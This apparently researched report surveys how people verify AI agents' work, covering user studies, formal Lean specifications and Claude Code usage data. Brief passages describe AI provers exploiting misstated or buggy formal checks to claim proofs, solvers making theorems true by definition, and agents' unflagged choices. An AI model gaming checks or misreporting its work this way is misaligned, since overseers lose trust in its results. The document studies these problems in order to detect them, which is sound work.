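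The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from an agent based on GPT-5, four with the ordinary log and four with a new interface. The new interface added requirements and assumptions to the log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

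| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra mistakes with the ordinary log were right answers that participants rejected, so the new interface didn't help them find more errors.

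The samples are too small to support many firm conclusions. The researchers report standardized effect sizes, where 0 means no difference and 0.8 counts as large. The 95% intervals for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94) and time spent catching an error (−1.54 to 0.12) both include zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes it. A study would need about 140 judgments of wrong answers with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, even if every judgment were independent.

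Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several expected to put in less effort in everyday use.

The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, but a product would need a model to find them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this. It tests whether a monitor can identify important choices that an agent didn't point out to the user.

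### What programmers check before accepting code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed how people reviewed an agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

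Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them when it totaled each member's charges. Only one of 12 fixed code that merged back-to-back class times when it should have merged only overlapping ones.

The researchers traced how far each review got.

| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
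|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less direct routes, one of them by reading and editing the code.

Most of the failures happened between the first two stages. People reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and both were unlikely to expose the problem with refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. A reviewer has to ask what the task requires for refunds to think of that test, so a good check of the result can depend on the same question as a check of the agent's understanding. Reviewers can't tell from the code alone whether an agent misunderstood refunds or made a slip, but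 the test catches the defect in both cases.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence ranged from 3.8 to 4.5 across the tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Many participants seem to have based their confidence on signs of success that were present whether or not the code was right. One "assumed the solution was correct" after the example tests and supplied checks passed.

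Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although the longer time includes the repair itself. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5).

Other studies also found that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. In the study of 20 professionals by Ma and colleagues, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were more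 confident in their output afterwards, but their output was no more valid or complete.

Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognized more of the defects. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

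Any extra caution may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to worry about agents that are usually right.

### Evidence that people can open and test

The HANSEL system (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the reviewer working copies of the web pages behind an answer, rather than a log or summary to read. It uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on, then reopens them with the same searches and filters and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong city in the search box and change it there.

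The researchers tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong. For comparison, each person reviewed four of the answers with only the agent's log and links to its sources. Participants had to submit the right answer, not just spot errors.

| | Log and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions | 75% | 82% |
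| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was statistically significant, and participants found the work easier. The difference in accuracy wasn't significant. When the agent was wrong, the difference was two submissions out of 28. Participants' confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, as it did with the list of requirements.

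HANSEL saved time because people didn't have to repeat the agent's searches. They made half of their correct submissions without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 when they had only the log and links. But some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, without looking carefully at whether it had carried them out correctly. HANSEL can also leave out a page that would reveal an error. In a separate test on 96 runs, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

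Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on accuracy in *From Review to Reuse*. Their tool turns a finished run into a graph of steps, and users can open each step to see its input and output. Twenty people reviewed runs that all contained an error. In some, the prompt didn't match the task described to the participant, and in others the agent didn't follow the prompt. The table shows how often participants recognized that the run had failed.

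| Source of the error | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt didn't match the intended task | 5 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Agent didn't follow the prompt | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |
| All errors | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

In one task, the user wanted relevant news articles posted to a chat channel and the rest saved to a spreadsheet, but the prompt swapped the two destinations. The agent followed the prompt and so did the wrong task. The graph made the error visible because each group of articles had its own branch leading to the wrong place. The graph helped less when the agent accepted a job applicant from a fictional place as European, because the reviewer had to question a single detail in a CV. Each kind of error came from only two tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

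This result may not conflict with the flowchart's poor results, because the flowchart study had no group that judged the same answers without a flowchart and so can't show that the flowchart did harm. The wrong answers in that study also seem to have depended more on details, such as whether enough parents had recommended a hike, than on how the steps fitted together. In the study by Wu and colleagues, every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may have made people better at finding errors or only more suspicious.

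Accuracy also varied with how people used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output judged 1 of 10 runs correctly, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, judged 17 of 23 correctly. People chose how to review, so part of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to compare sources.

### Why a reasonable process is convincing

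In the study of the three summaries, six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is much the same reason people trust plausible plans. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers usually come with one too. An agent that visits the right website but reads the wrong row follows the same general steps as one that reads the right row. Suppose 72% of an agent's reports are right, as in the earlier example, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of right reports and 90% of wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable process should raise her estimate that the report is right only from 72% to 73%.

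A check mark beside each requirement can cause the same problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues displayed a check mark whenever the agent's log recorded the requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. The mark repeated the agent's own account, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a separate check. The researchers suspect that the green marks made people more confident in wrong answers, although they didn't test a version without them.

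The source of supporting information may matter more than the amount. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a document. A model's explanation made people accept more answers and catch fewer of the AI's errors, while passages retrieved from the document made them accept fewer answers. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), all ten participants thought a full explanation and the code were not enough to trust a result they couldn't see.

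Unlike a check mark, a stated assumption such as "assumes the family lives outside Washington State" gives the user something to compare with what she already knows. In the third study, however, participants only imagined making the requests, so they had no home address or preferences of their own to compare with the assumptions. Several said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life. Because the new interface combined assumptions with check marks, the study can't show whether one helped while the other encouraged overreliance.

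### Comparing the two kinds of check on the same tasks

None of these experiments compares checking only the agent's understanding with checking only its result on the same tasks. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a study of 15 programmers. Participants looked for the one correct function among five suggestions, sometimes after answering questions about what the function should do. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty functions, and the correct one came from a programming benchmark.

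For example, users judged whether a function that looks for two lowercase words joined by an underscore should accept "Hello_world". The system then removed any suggestion whose behavior contradicted their answer. Each question worked as a small formal specification that the user could confirm or reject.

| | Chose correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the code directly | 40% | 328 seconds |
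| First judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supplied the expected result of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The differences in time were not significant, but answering the questions didn't seem to make the whole task longer.

This is good evidence for adding a reading check to an outcome check, at least for short functions. It doesn't show that the reading check could replace the outcome check, because everyone still had to review code. Removing one or two wrong suggestions also made the final choice easier. If a participant answered a test wrongly, that could remove the correct function. When asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0, half the participants gave 3 instead of 0.

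In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either after the agent had finished or at points along the way chosen by a mathematical model. On the same tasks, checking along the way took 13.5% less total time than checking at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. But participants were checking whether the agent's actions so far were correct, not specifically whether it had understood the task.

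In most of these studies, people caught between 30% and 68% of the wrong results, which suggests that the 70% assumed earlier for audits of the quarterly report was too high. If an audit catches less than 45% of wrong reports, it leaves the user with fewer right reports than the two-minute reading check does. However, reviewers in the web studies usually spent a few minutes on each answer, not 40, and the assumption that a reading check catches 70% of misreadings remains untested.

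A direct comparison of the two checks would need examples of correct results, misreadings and execution errors for the same tasks. Researchers could randomly assign people to check only the agent's understanding of the task, only its result, both or neither. The main measure would be how many tasks ended with the right result for a given amount of the user's time, including time spent on rework.

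As in a good test of plan previews, participants would need their own goals, or at least instructions that the agent hadn't seen. The agent would also have to write its own restatement or list of assumptions, because a list written by researchers can include choices that the agent made but would not have listed.

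## Checking a formal statement and leaving the rest to a machine

A reading check normally doesn't catch execution errors, so the user still has to check the result or accept some risk. In mathematics and parts of programming, however, a person can state the requirements for a correct result precisely enough for a computer to check whether the result meets them. The person then only has to confirm that these requirements, called the *specification*, match what they want.

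In the cost model, *e* is the chance that the agent does the work correctly. The computer's check raises *e* to 1 if the agent keeps trying until its work passes. For the quarterly report, the reading check alone brought the success rate to about 85%. If a computer could also reject every execution error, the rate would rise to 94% without taking more of the user's time, and the remaining 6% of reports would be accurate but cover the wrong quarters.

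### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI models write mathematics as code that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

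A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A component called the *kernel* checks that every step of the proof follows from Lean's axioms or from results it has already checked. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but in a plausible Lean version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that it is well formed.

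Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake, though perhaps only after a lot of wasted work. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory, an AI agent missed three false statements through several rounds of its own review. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

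### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* explains that two of the files contain everything Alpöge claimed to have proved.

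*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement of the hypothesis, which takes up two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The details matter here, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean version gives the negative exceptions as −2(*n* + 1), which correctly starts at −2 because *n* can be 0. It excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

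The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It is Mathlib's own version, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it was identical to the theorem in Alpöge's code.
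4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

The third check is necessary because 17 million lines of code could contain a different definition, hidden deliberately or introduced by accident. A theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis could then be about something easier. Comparing the theorem with a file that uses only Mathlib rules this out without anyone having to read the rest of the code.

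It also helped that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the argument. They had also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions in the same project. This is evidence that the underlying definitions are right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with the proof.

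The machine's part was quick. In Sutherland's tests, one checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. The human part is harder to measure. Anyone who knows Lean can read two lines, but their meaning depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on other definitions. Sutherland exported the five theorem statements with everything they rely on, and the file contains 51,692 definitions and results, compared with about 1.5 million for the full proof. Mathematicians could confirm the statement within a day because others had spent years building and reviewing the library.

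On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals. Everyone who had accepted the original statement could therefore leave checking the new proof to machines, and six kernels verified it in a five-hour run.

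None of this required anyone to understand the argument, and mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of AI models, but the 265-page draft of November 22 leaves thirteen hypotheses without a full proof and relies on the Lean code for some of its inputs.

The machine's check can also go wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a full check by the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Running several independently written checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, protects against a fault in any one of them.

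### Proofs of misstated problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics, even though people with expertise in Lean and the relevant field review every submission.

An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven slightly changed the problem without making it easier, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so proving one of them could have given a false impression of success.

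Some AI systems have proved misstated problems. The AI company Harmonic has used its system Aristotle on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a post by the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

Problem 124 was less straightforward. When news spread that Aristotle had proved it, Kevin Buzzard replied in Nguyễn and Buzzard's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, that someone first needed to confirm the statement. The formal version did contain an extra hypothesis by mistake, but the proof didn't use it. The larger issue was that Aristotle had proved the problem as Erdős wrote it, which was probably not how he meant it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that Erdős had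 left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result.

Comparing a formal statement with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports two problems the researchers found when they audited their Lean code: one formal statement didn't match the publication it came from, and another matched a publication that was itself wrong.

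Trying to write a formal statement can also reveal that a question is incomplete, much as asking a clarifying question can. Erdős problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed extra conditions, and the maintainer of the Erdős problems website revised the wording.

A solver may even be able to change the statement. Some problems ask for a number, which the solver fills in along with the proof. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that this can make the theorem true by definition. For example, if a problem asks for the largest possible size of some object, the solver could define its answer as "the largest possible size" and then prove that the answer equals the largest possible size. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the answer in advance or required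 it to meet further conditions.

Software can detect some faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of checkers on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Many of the other warnings concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is 0. In one problem, the hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. But these checkers can't detect when a sensible, provable statement describes the wrong problem.

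An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to reread the formal statement. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run automated provers on the open problems, and when they inspect the successful proofs and disproofs, they mostly find that the problem was misstated. They manually inspect any result on an open conjecture before they accept it.

Readers can also misunderstand what a machine has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Xena's count, 290 results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have assumed that the Lean proof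 covered the conjecture.

### A specification that a wrong program satisfies

Programmers can use the same approach. A *precondition* describes the inputs a program has to handle, and a *postcondition* describes what must be true of its output. Both can settle how to read a request. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A postcondition that each number in the output must appear exactly once in the input rules out the first reading.

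A postcondition is *sound* if it accepts every correct output and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. Researchers can estimate both from examples. They take inputs with known correct outputs and check that the postcondition accepts each pair. Then they alter the outputs to make them wrong and count how many the postcondition rejects.

Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It had two requirements: every element of the result must appear in both lists, and the result must contain no duplicates. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. The table shows whether the specification accepts that result and four wrong ones chosen for illustration.

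| Result | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this example, but it rejects only two of the four wrong results, so its completeness is 50%. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it for every input, and a computer could prove this. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result *exactly when* it is in both lists, so the program can't leave out a shared element.

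Expert reviewers had labeled the original specification "strong", but an automated completeness test found the gap. As with plans, people seem to find it easier to check what a specification requires than to notice what it leaves out. The automated test has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone supplying correct outputs and realistic mistakes. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

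### Asking users to confirm examples

Most users can't read formal logic, but they can often judge an example. Fakhoury and colleagues studied TiCoder, an early system that tried to settle a user's intent through tests. Programmers in the study chose the right function about twice as often when they had first judged two tests.

TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs from the same request. It then looks for inputs on which the candidates' outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. If the request is to find the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" wants each shared number to appear only once, so TiCoder discards the candidates that keep duplicates. Users can also answer that the behavior is undefined. Programmers can rerun the tests that users approve whenever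 the code changes.

Choosing questions this way saves the user from confirming behavior that all the candidates share. But if every candidate keeps duplicates, TiCoder has no disagreement to ask about. Saparina and Lapata's results suggest this could happen often, since repeated samples from an untrained model tended to reflect one reading of a question. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

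A few tests also leave most of a program's behavior unchecked. Postconditions apply to every input, and language models can write useful ones, but these are incomplete too. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, model-written postconditions caught one in eight.

### How often models write the wrong specification

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, trained models to write Lean specifications for programming problems. Their method pairs each postcondition, which describes correct outputs directly, with a second version that Lean can run on test cases. The researchers prove that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Running the tests gives quick feedback on the specification, and they used this feedback as a reward in training.

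Before training, the model Qwen3.8-27B produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 14.3% of the test problems. After training, it did so for 84.3%, more than any of the leading models it was compared with, although its training had used the same format as the test. On Verina, a benchmark by other researchers, its score rose from 21.9% to 90.5%.

Here, "acceptable" means that the specification compiled, passed the tests and passed review by language models acting as judges. To find out what these checks miss, the researchers manually reviewed 300 reference problems that had passed them. They found errors in 21, and attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more, so 22 of the 300 (7.3%) needed correction.

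Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions of the postcondition. A proof that the versions agree can't reveal such an error, because it never compares either of them with the original problem. Proving that a program satisfies the postcondition may not reveal it either, since the program can do what the wrong postcondition requires.

Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed still exposed other mistakes in 31 of the dataset's 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the judges. Nineteen of the mistakes were in the version that Lean can't run, which the tests had never checked.

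Wang and colleagues compare eight projects on writing specifications, including their own, and list no manual review for three of them. One of the three is Verus-SpecGym, which uses test cases to judge specifications in the programming language Verus. If the 300 reviewed problems are typical, such checks could miss a shared misunderstanding in about 3% of cases. That may be tolerable for training data, but a user who relies on a proof that her payment software is correct would probably want someone to read the specification.

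### When the statement is as hard to check as the work

The Riemann hypothesis fits into two lines only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Those lines contain no proof, but a mistake in any important definition could change what the statement means.

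Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the theorem in 2026. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain definitions essential to the statement's meaning. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic* groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern.

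According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the definitions were wrong, the group it should have described would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning works only because the statement is so demanding. A successful proof of a weak postcondition, like the one that accepted an empty list, is hardly any evidence that the postcondition is right.

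Most results so far are for short, self-contained functions, but real programs change stored data, wait for other systems and do several things at once. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events in no fixed order. Programmers also spend most of their time changing existing code. A request to fix one bug implies that everything else should keep working, and a full specification of "everything else" could be longer than the fix.

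Many tasks can be only partly formalized. For the quarterly report, the user could confirm a rule that Q1 contains every sale dated July to September and no others. A program could then check the table against the sales records, which would rule out the calendar-quarter mistake and the double-counted September invoices. No program could prove that the commentary is clear or that it emphasizes what the board cares about.

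The user would also need to understand the rule. A manager who can't read Lean or database code would need an English translation, which could be as vague as any other restatement. If the model that wrote the formal rule writes the translation from its own understanding of the request, both could contain the same misreading. It would be safer to ask the manager about a few specific cases, such as whether a sale on July 3 belongs in Q1, because the manager can answer without reading the rule.

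## How clarifying questions and plans are used in deployed agents

Most people who use agents type a request into a product and never write a formal rule. The product's makers have largely decided whether users see a question, a plan or a permission prompt before the agent acts. Usage records from these products cover far more people than any experiment, but they don't include what each user really wanted, so they can't show directly how often an agent misread a request.

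### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

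The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
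| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were plainly about an unclear request. The choices between approaches may have been about what to build or how to build it, and the categories don't separate the two. If they were all about what to build, nearly half the stops would have shown how the agent understood the task. The corrections people supplied also include both misunderstandings of the task and mistakes in carrying it out.

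The logs don't show whether the questions were needed. An agent that recognizes its own uncertainty would ask more on hard tasks, but so would one that asks whenever a request is long. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To find out whether a question was needed, researchers would have to know what the agent would have done without the answer, as they did when they replayed conversations with simulated users. The logs also don't include questions that the agent should have asked but didn't. Claude itself sorted the sessions into categories, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

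Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. At the time, they had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks.

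If so, these users are checking how the agent understood the task during the work instead of before it. That usually wastes little time, because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds before Claude stopped. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and a question at the start of such a turn could save much more time. People also seem to supervise hard tasks less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

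### Approving actions and approving plans

A permission prompt shows one proposed action, such as running a command. Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task and wait for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

Most permission prompts concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. To test whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic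 also had a reason to emphasize the weakness of manual approval, because it published the result to explain why an automated check would replace most of these prompts.

Repeated confirmation therefore seems to make people less attentive. Plans come up less often and cover more, which may be why people review them more carefully. The 39% is close to the 42% in the Excel experiment, where 10 of 24 participants changed the agent's first plan.

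But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many misreadings people catch. A user might reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the task, because she prefers another method, or because the plan gave her a new idea. If the agent misread 20 requests in 100, as in the quarterly report example, and users rejected all 20 of those plans, the other 19 of the 39 rejections would still have a different cause. If it misread only 2 in 100, at least 37 of the 39 rejections would have a different cause. Users could also reject many plans and still approve some that were based on a misreading.

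### Who decides what the task is

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

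That leaves Claude with about 30% of the planning decisions. Some of these will have been harmless choices of method, and others assumptions about what the user wanted. The study doesn't show how many of them users noticed.

Many developers say they want to keep control of what a task is for. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 171 people who use coding agents. The table shows who respondents thought should do most of each job.

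| | People | Both equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Develop and critique ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Review a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Judge whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

These developers were more willing to share the detailed checking of results with an agent than to let it decide what counts as a right result. They also wanted to make the final decision before release. The sample isn't representative, since the researchers recruited through personal networks and LinkedIn, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany.

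Agent sessions succeed more often when users know their subject. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand and judge whether the session succeeded, requiring hard evidence such as passing tests. By this standard, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors.

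The expertise rating depended partly on how precisely people framed their instructions, so the result could mean that clear requests prevent misreadings. It could equally mean that experts are better at spotting errors, because the rating also considered what users asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. Experts didn't need to know how to program; one of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts.

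### What happens when nobody asks

Ordinary chatbots leave most misunderstandings for the user to discover. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of conversations with OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. They used a language model to label the purpose of each message.

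| Share of messages | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The human assistants sought clarification no more often than the models did, so a low rate of questions isn't a fault in itself. But users corrected the models six times as often as they corrected the human assistants. The human assistants asked for further information much more often than the models did, which may have prevented some misunderstandings. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections are difficult to compare directly because their tasks differed.

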